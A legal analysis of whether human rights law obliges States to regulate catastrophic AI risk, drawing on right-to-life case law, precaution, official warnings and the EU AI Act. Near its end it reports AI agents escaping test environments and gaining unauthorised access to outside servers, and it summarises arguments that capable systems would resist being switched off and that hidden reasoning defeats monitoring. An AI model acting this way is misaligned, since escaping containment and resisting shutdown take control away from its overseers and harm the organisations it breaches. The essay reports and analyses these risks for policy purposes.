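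The Court's reassurance that there was "no risk of a vacuum" in the protection of rights holds much less well for AI. The Court reasoned that each State is accountable for its own share of the problem. In Europe this is roughly true of emissions, since residents of each State can bring a case against that State. But if the main sources of a danger are in the United States and China, nobody can bring a case in Strasbourg against the governments best placed to control it.

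### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a different approach in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017), which Colombia requested out of concern about large construction projects in the Caribbean. The judges held that people abroad come within a State's jurisdiction if an activity in its territory causes a violation of their rights and the State has effective control over that activity. They reasoned that that State is the one in a position to prevent the harm.

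The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted this test in *Sacchi et al. v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from several countries, including Chiara Sacchi of Argentina and Greta Thunberg of Sweden, complained about the climate policies of five States. The committee accepted that Argentina had jurisdiction over the children who lived elsewhere, because it could regulate its emissions and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Like the young Portuguese applicants, the children lost because they had not first used the national courts.

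In *Duarte Agostinho* the European Court of Human Rights considered both decisions and declined to follow them, because they rested on a concept of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognise. It was entitled to, since each body interprets a different treaty. But its concern about unlimited obligations is less persuasive for a danger that a State can control at the source. The United Kingdom already owes people in London a duty to regulate a dangerous laboratory there. If it owed the same duty to people in Lisbon, many more people could complain, but the inspectors would have hardly any more work, because a safety rule that protects London from an escaped virus or an uncontrolled AI system also protects Lisbon.

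The Inter-American test would suit AI, but its reach is limited because it comes from the American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Individuals can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States under an older declaration that also protects the right to life, but the United States regards the Commission's recommendations as non-binding.

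### What General comment No. 36 says about people abroad

The UN Human Rights Committee's Comment comes close to the Inter-American view. Paragraph 22 requires States to take measures to ensure that activities in their territory are consistent with the right to life if those activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. It expressly includes activities by companies based in the State and activities that take place only partly there. Paragraph 63 defines jurisdiction as power or effective control over a person's *enjoyment* of the right to life, which is very nearly the test of control over interests that the Strasbourg Court rejected.

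The Committee applied this definition in *A.S. and others v. Italy* (2020), a complaint about a boat that sank in the Mediterranean in 2013, killing more than 200 people. Relatives of some of the dead complained that Italy had been too slow to send help. The boat was in international waters, in an area where Malta was responsible for rescues. The Committee nevertheless found that the passengers had been within Italy's jurisdiction, because they had called the Italian authorities for help, an Italian navy ship was close by, and Italy's decisions affected them directly and foreseeably. Several members dissented. The case helps claimants abroad, but the passengers were particular people who had asked a particular State to save them, and a person in Nairobi has no such connection with a laboratory in Paris.

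The United States disputes the whole approach. Article 2 of the Covenant protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government has long argued that a person must satisfy both conditions. That is the more natural reading. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has nevertheless held since 2004 that the Covenant can apply when a State exercises jurisdiction abroad. It found that the drafters chose the wording of Article 2 to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their home State that their State of residence should provide, not to let States escape their obligations when they exercise jurisdiction abroad. In 2025 the ICJ repeated this position but declined to say exactly when a State exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, so it has neither confirmed nor rejected the Committee's wider view.

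### The duty one State owes another

States also have a duty to one another to prevent significant harm across borders, and a government can rely on it without showing that its people are within the other State's jurisdiction. The arbitral tribunal in *Trail Smelter* (1941) held that no State may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another, after fumes from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, the ICJ held more broadly that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

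The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The Court held that this duty binds all States under customary law, including States outside the climate treaties. The duty is one of due diligence, so a State breaches it by failing to use the means reasonably available, not merely because harm occurs. States must pass suitable laws, enforce them against private companies, assess risks and actively seek the scientific information they need. As under the human rights treaties, a State that fails to regulate a company is responsible for its own failure.

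Two parts of this reasoning would help with an unlikely catastrophe. The ICJ judges risk by the probability and severity of harm together and demands more care as either increases, whereas the Osman test takes almost no account of severity. The ICJ also treats precaution as part of due diligence and agrees with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a State may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks".

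The opinion does not establish a duty to regulate AI, though. Its rule concerns environmental harm, and an AI system that helped someone spread a disease might kill millions of people without damaging the environment. The ICJ also had unusually strong evidence. It called the standard of diligence for climate change "stringent" after finding the risk indisputably established, and it relied throughout on IPCC reports. A government accused of failing to regulate AI would reply that there is no comparable scientific consensus on AI's risks.

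*Corfu Channel* offers a way round the first difficulty because it concerned mines that damaged warships, not harm to the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities offer another, because they cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment. The articles are not binding, but the ICJ cites them. Their definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", but they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A State could argue that software has none, but the argument would be weak if the software had opened a valve or helped someone to make a virus.

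The rule is therefore broad enough to cover AI, but enforcing it would be difficult. The ICJ held that any State, even one that has suffered no injury, may demand that another stop breaking its climate obligations, because all States share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. It did not extend this right to every danger that threatens all States. The ICJ also cannot decide a dispute unless the States involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given general acceptance. Another government could still protest, negotiate or ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI.

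*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law, not just of environmental law, and that it obliges States to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI under the right to life. If that is right, China owes this duty even though it has not ratified the Covenant. The ICJ did not go that far, since it discussed precaution as a guide to preventing environmental harm. Even if the argument is correct, a claimant in Lisbon or Nairobi would have no court in which to use it against China.

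### A State that hosts a frontier developer

The State where a company builds the most capable AI systems has the most power over the danger. It could require a licence before the company trains a large system, send in inspectors, require safety tests before release and stop a project that fails them. No other government can do all of this without the company's cooperation.

A State's treaties determine which bodies it must answer to. The United States must defend its record to the Human Rights Committee in periodic reviews. It has also accepted a procedure under Article 41 of the Covenant that allows other States that have accepted it, such as Germany, to complain to the Committee about the United States. The Committee would then try to help the two States reach a friendly settlement, but it could not issue a binding judgment. Governments have shown almost no interest in the procedure since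 it became available in 1979. China reports to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, among other bodies.

People in the United Kingdom can bring complaints against it to the European Court of Human Rights. People in France, where the AI company Mistral is based, can bring complaints against France to that court or to the Human Rights Committee, and France may also owe duties to people abroad under paragraph 22. A person in Nairobi could therefore try to bring a complaint against France to the Committee, but not against Kenya, which has not accepted individual complaints. They would still have to show that they were a victim, and the nuclear complaints show how hard that is. French residents must choose carefully between the court and the Committee, because France does not allow the Committee to consider a case that another international body has already examined.

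### A State that hosts data centres or supplies chips

Ireland has many data centres, South Korea makes memory chips for AI, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These States cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but they control things it needs. They could license exports, require data centre operators to identify their customers and report very large computing projects, and keep the power to switch a system off.

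These three States accept individual complaints to the Committee, and the words "in whole or in part" in paragraph 22 favour a claimant, because a developer that trains or runs a dangerous system in a data centre near Dublin carries out part of the activity in Ireland. The main obstacle to a claim is the word "direct". If the Irish authorities learn that a system in a rented data centre is attacking hospitals in Portugal and leave it running, the effect on patients is direct and foreseeable, and Ireland could end the attack within minutes. The link is weaker if a Dutch machine prints chips in Taiwan that a company in Texas later uses to train a dangerous system. The Netherlands is then several steps removed from any deaths, and most chips from the same machine will be used for harmless work.

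The Comment also recalls that States must not aid or assist others in violating the right to life. This rule generally applies only if the supplier knows what it is helping with. Selling chips to the AI industry would hardly be enough, but continuing to supply a developer after credible warnings about a specific dangerous project might be. Before the Strasbourg court, these States would be responsible only to people within their jurisdiction, so a patient in Portugal could not use the Convention against Ireland.

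### A State that only uses the systems

Portugal has the clearest duty towards the person in Lisbon, because that person lives in its territory, but it has little influence over a developer abroad. Portugal could keep untested systems out of hospitals and power stations, make safety information a condition of access to its market, prepare for emergencies and press other governments to act. Paragraph 22 also requires States to protect people from foreign companies operating in their territory, so Portugal could not use the company's American nationality as an excuse.

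These measures work best when the danger arises from use inside the country, for example if a hospital gives a foreign system control over its drug supply. They do much less against a system that escapes from a laboratory in another country. Portugal's duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a court would not blame it for failing to inspect a building in California, but might well blame it for having no emergency plan. But if a developer publishes a system for anyone to download, people in Portugal can run and modify it on their own computers, where Portuguese police and regulators have authority.

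### Whether one State's efforts would make a difference

Each of these governments could argue that regulating its own part of the industry would not remove a global risk. This kind of argument has repeatedly failed in climate cases. In *Duarte Agostinho* the European Court of Human Rights repeated its answer from *KlimaSeniorinnen* that each State is responsible for its own share. In *Sacchi* the Committee on the Rights of the Child held that a State remains individually responsible even though climate change has collective causes.

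The International Court of Justice added that an injured State may hold one wrongdoer responsible without proceeding against all the others. A State can also break its duty without causing any damage. Causation matters when someone claims compensation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the injury. The Strasbourg Court similarly did not require strict proof of causation in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where it held that a measure need only have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

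These replies suit emissions particularly well, because every tonne that a country avoids makes the problem slightly smaller. AI regulation can work the same way. Suppose five companies in five countries each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them will is about 9.6 per cent. If one government's safety rules cut its own company's risk to 0.5 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 8.2 per cent, which is still a serious danger.

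The calculation assumes that the other four companies carry on as before. If the regulated company moves to a country without rules, the total returns to 9.6 per cent, and if its rivals take more risks to overtake it, the total could rise. A government that showed either outcome was likely would have a better defence than one that argued only that its share was small. It would still have to explain why it had not chosen a measure that companies could not avoid by moving, such as controls on exports or on access to its market.

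It would also have to explain what it had done to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. The ICJ held that States have a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. That duty does not automatically cover AI, but the same reasoning applies. A government that argues that international action is needed would be in a weak position if it had refused to take part in any.

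## Whether advanced AI is a known danger to life in the legal sense

A claim against any government will fail unless advanced AI is a danger to life and the government knew or should have known it. No court appears to have decided whether a State violates the right to life by leaving catastrophic AI risk unregulated. The case law on AI was still at an initial stage in December 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on technologies such as facial recognition and the interception of data, and *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a Council of Europe handbook on AI, anticipates that the Court will apply the Convention to AI cases.

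Scholars have written little on the subject either. In *Agora*, Sancin (2024), who dissented in the Torres Strait case, found no in-depth research on how AI and the right to life interact, although many writers had discussed AI's effects on privacy and discrimination. Druzin and two other law professors in Hong Kong have published the fullest argument that States must regulate the risk of extinction from AI.

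### The argument from precaution

Druzin and colleagues reason in four steps:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the chance is not zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a State for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm.
3. This principle forms part of the State's duty to protect life.
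4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

They rely on human rights partly because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, whereas it would be hard to find an international tribunal with the power to apply precaution to AI on its own.

For the first step, Druzin and colleagues describe two technical problems. The control problem is how people can keep authority over a system more intelligent than they are, and the alignment problem is how to give a system goals that match what people want. They draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach the goal. Developers who solved only the control problem could still correct a system that misbehaved, but developers who solved neither problem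 could not. Such a system might also improve its own abilities too quickly for anyone to respond, although Druzin and colleagues accept that its progress could slow or stop.

"Not zero" is a weak premise, because almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster, and no State could regulate every danger with a probability above zero. A better premise available to Druzin and colleagues is that many specialists take this danger seriously and can explain how it might arise. That is closer to the "plausible indications of potential risks" that international courts have used in environmental cases.

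They also say scientists sometimes agree that a risk exists but not on how likely it is, and sometimes disagree about whether it exists at all. They put the risk of extinction from AI in the second group. This makes their task harder, because in *Cannavacciuolo*, the Land of Fires case, the European Court of Human Rights used precaution against a hazard that everyone accepted was real.

### Whether precaution applies outside the environment

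Druzin and colleagues have considerable evidence that the precautionary principle has spread. It appears in treaties on climate change, the oceans, biodiversity and dangerous chemicals. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets governments adopt provisional food safety measures when the science is incomplete. The European Union's General Court has held that the principle protects public health and consumer safety as well as the environment, and has called it a general principle of EU law. Druzin and colleagues add that the declarations behind the principle were meant to protect people, so it would be odd to apply it to rivers but not to human survival.

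That is a good reason for States to extend the principle, but it does not show that they have done so. The article's own footnotes cite contrary authorities. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle's reach "is restricted to the environment". In a 1998 dispute about hormones in meat, the WTO's Appellate Body said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Even for the environment, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only "a trend towards" customary status in 2011.

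The same tribunal has since said, in 2024, that States must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence in its 2025 opinion. But both opinions concerned climate change, so the second step is a reasonable prediction of how the law will develop rather than settled law.

Several of the authorities also allow a State to act without requiring it to. In a WTO dispute about asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. This would help a State defend AI restrictions against a trading partner's complaint, but it would not help a citizen whose government had done nothing. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this weaker reading of precaution but prefer the stronger one.

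Their best example of an obligation is *Pillbox 38* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered rules on electronic cigarettes. The court held that the authorities had to act once they became aware of "serious scientific information" about the potential risks of a fairly new product. The comparison with AI is attractive but limited, because the court was applying EU law, which does not bind the United States or China.

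### Whether the right-to-life cases support the argument

The third step depends on decisions about the environment and about disasters that had already happened. The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion calls for precaution against serious and irreversible damage "to the environment", and the Human Rights Committee's only reference to precaution in *General comment No. 36* is also limited to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite the Torres Strait case to show that a threat 10 to 15 years away can matter, but the islanders lost their claim under the right to life.

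Druzin and colleagues use the Strasbourg cases even more loosely. They first describe *Tătar*, the Romanian cyanide case, correctly as a case about private and family life, but later count it among the authorities on the right to life. They also cite the rubbish tip at Ümraniye and the reservoir at Vladivostok as activities whose threat to life had not yet materialised, although both disasters had happened by the time of the judgments. The cases support part of their argument by showing that a State's duty begins before the disaster, but not that a court would find a breach while the hazard was still untested.

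The law on hospitals better supports Druzin and colleagues' argument. The European Court of Human Rights requires States to make hospitals protect their patients' lives, even when no particular patient faces a specific threat. This framework duty suits an argument about a whole industry. But many people doubt that AI could end human life, while the danger from badly run hospitals is undisputed. *Cannavacciuolo* is now a better authority than *Tătar* because, unlike *Tătar*, it concerned the right to life.

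A judge who accepted the first three steps might still have little idea what to order. Druzin and colleagues borrow the Court's list of what regulation must cover, from licensing to supervision, and add a continuing duty to assess risks. They leave the specific forms of regulation to later research. A State could therefore claim to comply by requiring a yearly report from each developer, and a campaigner could reply that only a ban would satisfy the duty.

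In one passage they go much further and argue that authorities should not allow AI products on the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Few medicines or aircraft would meet that standard. They argue that developers should have to prove their products are safe because developers have most of the relevant information, but they concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice refused to shift it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river.

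*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more briefly. The paper is mainly about whether people could still switch off future AI systems that had legal rights. It starts from the premise that States must already protect people from AI as individuals, as members of communities and "as a species". It cites the *Osman* judgment for this, although the Osman family lost. The Convention and the Covenant give the right to life to each person, not to the human species.

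### A narrower argument

A claimant can avoid most of these difficulties by relying on the ordinary rules about dangerous activities. The claimant would argue that developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) endangers life, that the government knows this, and that the danger is real and close enough to require action. This argument does not depend on a general principle of precaution, and it would still work if Trouwborst is right.

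Article 2 can apply to an activity that is harmless on most days, as it did to the dumping of household waste at Ümraniye. This weakens the argument a government would probably make first, that writing software is not dangerous because nobody dies when a company trains a model and most people use the result for harmless tasks such as drafting letters. Frontier developers also do more than train models. They give their systems access to computers, use them to help build their successors and release them to strangers, and each of these steps could put other people in danger.

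The harder question is whether the activity is dangerous *by nature*. If it is, the Court's full list of regulatory requirements would apply. Unlike asbestos or explosives, frontier AI has no record of mass death, so a claimant would have to rely on what its makers and regulators say about it and how they treat it. For example, the British government runs an institute to test frontier models for serious risks, which it does not do for ordinary software such as word processors.

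Accidents during testing provide some direct evidence. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped supposedly controlled environments and gained access to another organisation's servers, and that several companies disclosed similar incidents. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) observes that the case for limits on AI, once based on extrapolation, now rests partly on incident reports.

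These incidents concerned computers, so they do not prove a threat to life on their own. They are still evidence that containment can fail, just as a gas leak that hurts nobody is evidence that the tank leaks. They do not show how much harm a more capable system would do if it escaped. On this evidence, a court could fairly hold that the framework duty applies to frontier AI, but it is less certain that it would also call the activity inherently dangerous.

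### What officials have said

Governments would find it hard to claim that they had not been warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In January 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of an "existential threat" from the uncontrolled development of AI. Druzin and colleagues quote both statements.

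Türk (2026), the UN's human rights chief, has since addressed the subject in *HRC 63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He shared industry insiders' concern "that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity", called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety "before it is too late", and asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on limits. The Council consists of 47 States and is separate from the Human Rights Committee. The Next Web points out that the Council cannot bind States, but a warning can put a government on notice without being binding.

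A government's lawyer would look for the specific risks behind the word "existential". GDN Online reports that Türk's office described the risks as including disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. Those are serious problems, and a failure of hospital or emergency services could kill people, but they are far less severe than extinction.

The most important warning came from the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK's science and technology department. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on 29 November, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that they remained "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They mentioned "potentially significant consequences for harm". Burnham read out parts of the letter at a parliamentary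 hearing the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In blunter passages quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. They concluded that present safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

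Burnham publicly accepted the warning in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which removes one of the main ways of checking what they are doing.

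These statements are not all independent. Druzin had signed a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a campaign and research group, and Dowden's words closely follow it. Burnham relied on the institute's letter and on conversations with the heads of AI companies. An expert opinion does not become more reliable in proportion to the number of officials who repeat it. But a claimant cites these statements mainly to show that the government knew of the concern, and repetition is good evidence of that.

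### The methane report and the AI letter

The institute's letter resembles the 1991 report on the tip at Ümraniye in some respects. Technical specialists wrote both documents, addressed each to someone with the power to act, and warned that the necessary safeguards were missing. The letter also came from the State's own staff, so the United Kingdom could hardly argue, as Türkiye did of the report, that it had no official standing.

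The 1991 experts, however, warned about one site and the houses beside it, whereas the directors described an industry-wide trend and did not identify a particular system that was about to kill people. Their main conclusion is about what AI "could" do on the current course. Their warning is enough for the framework duty, but probably not for the operational duty, because an official who read the letter would not know which company to visit or which system to stop.

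A test report on a particular model would be much closer to the methane report. If the institute found that a named system could cause mass death and that its safeguards did not work, the government would know both the source of the danger and who controlled it. But the institute can report only on systems it can examine. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeats a *Financial Times* report that the American company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A State that lets developers decide whether their systems are tested risks the criticism that it ought to have known what the tests would have shown.

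At Ümraniye, the judges could name a safeguard that would probably have worked. The AI Security Institute's directors, however, reported that no known method makes a model reliably obey its developers. This makes the danger look worse but the breach harder to prove, because a government can argue that it could not have required a safeguard nobody had invented. The claimant could answer that the State could still have slowed or restricted the activity until one existed, just as a council that does not know how to make a tip safe can stop sending waste to it.

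Other governments cannot avoid this knowledge by leaving the research to the British, because the letter is on a public website and they ought to know of it. France or Germany might dispute the directors' conclusions, but would need to base its disagreement on its own assessment.

### How likely and how soon

Experts give very different estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years, according to AJ Bell. In a 2022 survey cited by Druzin and colleagues, over a third of the researchers who responded believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues also cite two forecasters, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who in 2023 put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent.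 If they were right, the chance of extinction from such a system by that date would be even lower.

These figures measure different things. The survey was about what AI could do, so it reveals little about how likely the respondents thought that was. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of an invention rather than a disaster. Hubinger's statement, as reported, concerned the chance of AI *posing* a species-ending risk, which is not quite the chance of extinction. The low forecast also now looks weaker in one respect, since the AI Security Institute says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this has sped up development.

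If Hubinger meant a 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years, and the risk were the same each year, the annual risk would be about 1 per cent. That matches the earlier example of the gas tank, whose neighbours had the stronger claim. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check Hubinger's figure against, so a court would have to decide how far to trust his judgment.

Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero. If one competent expert says 10 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent, and a minister has no reason to prefer either, they should act as if the risk were about 5 per cent. An official who chose the lower figure for convenience would need to justify that choice. Still, when estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, it is harder to show the "sufficiently ascertainable" threat that the Court described in *Cannavacciuolo*.

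Without an agreed mechanism for how AI would kill people, experts will also disagree about which law would have had a real prospect of preventing the deaths. The residents of the Land of Fires did not have to identify the substance that threatened them, but they knew it came from waste, so mapping and removing the waste would clearly help. With AI, rules against stealing models would do nothing about a system that escaped by itself. Testing and the power to halt a project are easier to defend, because they would help against several of the proposed mechanisms.

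Immediacy is the weakest part of the case. The methane was already under the hillside at Ümraniye. By contrast, the official analysis of a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 described the bill's purpose as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A court would find it difficult to call the danger from an uninvented model immediate. The claimant could answer with the framework duty, which does not depend on immediacy. If AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help, there might also be too little time for a parliament to do anything useful once the danger becomes immediate.

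Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect more time. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they do not assume that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, may take years to adopt a system that a laboratory has finished. This is a strong objection to the claim that mass death is close, at least where the harm depends on institutions choosing to use AI. It is weaker where the harm comes from a criminal who needs nobody's approval, or from a system that has escaped.

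A State could not fairly rely on their work to justify inaction, because they call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### The lives that AI might save

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. He argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, whereas experts do not agree that it threatens human existence. Two other critics, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, warn that a precautionary approach would discourage useful inventions and slow economic growth.

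Their objection is especially strong under the right to life, because some of the benefits are lives saved. Burnham said AI could help transform healthcare. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended in 2021 that States use AI to protect the right to life, including by controlling disease outbreaks. A government that blocked a system able to find new medicines could face complaints from patients as well as companies.

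Suppose a safety rule delays such a system by a year in a country of 60 million people, and 10,000 patients die whom the system would have saved. To prevent as many deaths on average as it caused, the rule would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed the whole population by 1 in 6,000. If it reduced that chance by 1 in 100, it would prevent sixty times as many deaths as it caused. If it did not reduce the chance at all, the 10,000 deaths would have brought no benefit. Nobody can measure the reduction this precisely, so this calculation cannot decide a case. But it does show that McGinnis needs to believe either that the risk is tiny or that regulation would barely reduce it.

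Druzin and colleagues respond to McGinnis by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whose criticism of precaution McGinnis also uses. Sunstein thinks that strong versions of the precautionary principle can paralyse governments, but he makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he writes, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest measures that will work.

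Waiting for better knowledge is sensible only if someone is collecting it and will have it before the harm occurs. McGinnis's argument is therefore strongest against a general ban and weakest against a duty to test systems and report accidents, since that duty would produce the knowledge he wants. Many rules for frontier developers would also not affect specialised medical tools. The benefits of AI bear mainly on how much a State must do, and they do not make the danger unknown.

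### Cyberattacks and engineered diseases

Much of this uncertainty disappears when the danger is a disaster that kills hundreds or thousands of people rather than everyone. For example, a criminal might use AI to disable the computers that run a hospital or a water supply, and judges could understand how people might die without a theory of superintelligence.

The evidence is also more recent and more concrete. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The Prime Minister's Office said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not finished their work, and the target was a department that pays social benefits, not a hospital.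 Still, a government that publishes such information can no longer call the danger speculative.

A claimant could combine this evidence with existing law more easily than in an extinction case, citing the Human Rights Committee's recommendation on cyberattacks and the Strasbourg judgments about criminals in Pernik and Campania. A patient who depends on a machine in a poorly protected hospital has a better claim to be personally at risk than someone who fears for humanity as a whole.

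Misuse of AI to make a biological weapon falls between the two. Governments know how epidemics kill people, and they already control dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that keep them. It is uncertain how much an AI system would add to what a malicious person could do with textbooks and a search engine. If it added little, regulating the system would have no real prospect of preventing an attack. If tests showed that it gave an untrained person expert help, the government would have specific knowledge about a particular product, as it would from a report about a leaking tank.

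Lawmakers can also define this kind of harm without agreeing on whether AI could end all human life. The harms covered by the vetoed California bill included "mass casualties" and damage of at least $500 million. A court could use a similar threshold to decide which systems are dangerous enough to need special rules.

Claimants who rely on a narrower danger may get only a narrower remedy. A State could respond to a case about cyberattacks by improving hospital security, and leave developers free to build systems that nobody knows how to control. A claimant who wants more should ask for measures that address both dangers, such as compulsory testing before release and a regulator with the power to stop a project. The risk of extinction would then support the claim as a reason for greater diligence, and the claim would not fail if the judges thought extinction unlikely.

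## Whether existing AI laws meet the duty

By December 2026 several governments had regulated advanced AI to some degree. The European Union can inspect the most capable models and fine their developers. California has a law on frontier AI in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom, whose specialists wrote the warning letter of November 2026, has no dedicated AI act. The Ümraniye judgment lists what regulation must contain, and that list can be used to compare these governments' approaches.

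### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has applied in stages since 2025. Its rules for frontier developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission.

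Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these developers four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, its release or its use.
- They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
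- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail. Under its safety chapter, every signatory must examine the risks of loss of human control and help with biological weapons, and should let outside evaluators test its models, with some exceptions. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, sets out the reporting deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health.

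Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing does not prove compliance, because codes of practice have only "limited legal effect", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Under Article 92 in the European Commission's consolidated text, it can now demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern, and also lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are in effect orders, because Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide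 turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for a company that ignores them.

### What the 2026 amendment delayed

The July amendment postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI, but kept the dates for general-purpose models. Rules for uses such as recruitment and the control of water and electricity supplies will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were not ready and national authorities were not in place.

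A court would probably accept a delay with a stated reason and a fixed end. But the postponed rules cover some of the most ordinary ways AI could kill someone, such as a fault in a system that controls a water supply. If such a fault killed someone in 2027, the victim's family could ask what protected the public during the delay.

The amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. But they can enter only premises in the EU, so they cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Many of the safety rules they might enforce with these powers have also been postponed.

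### The first attempts at enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

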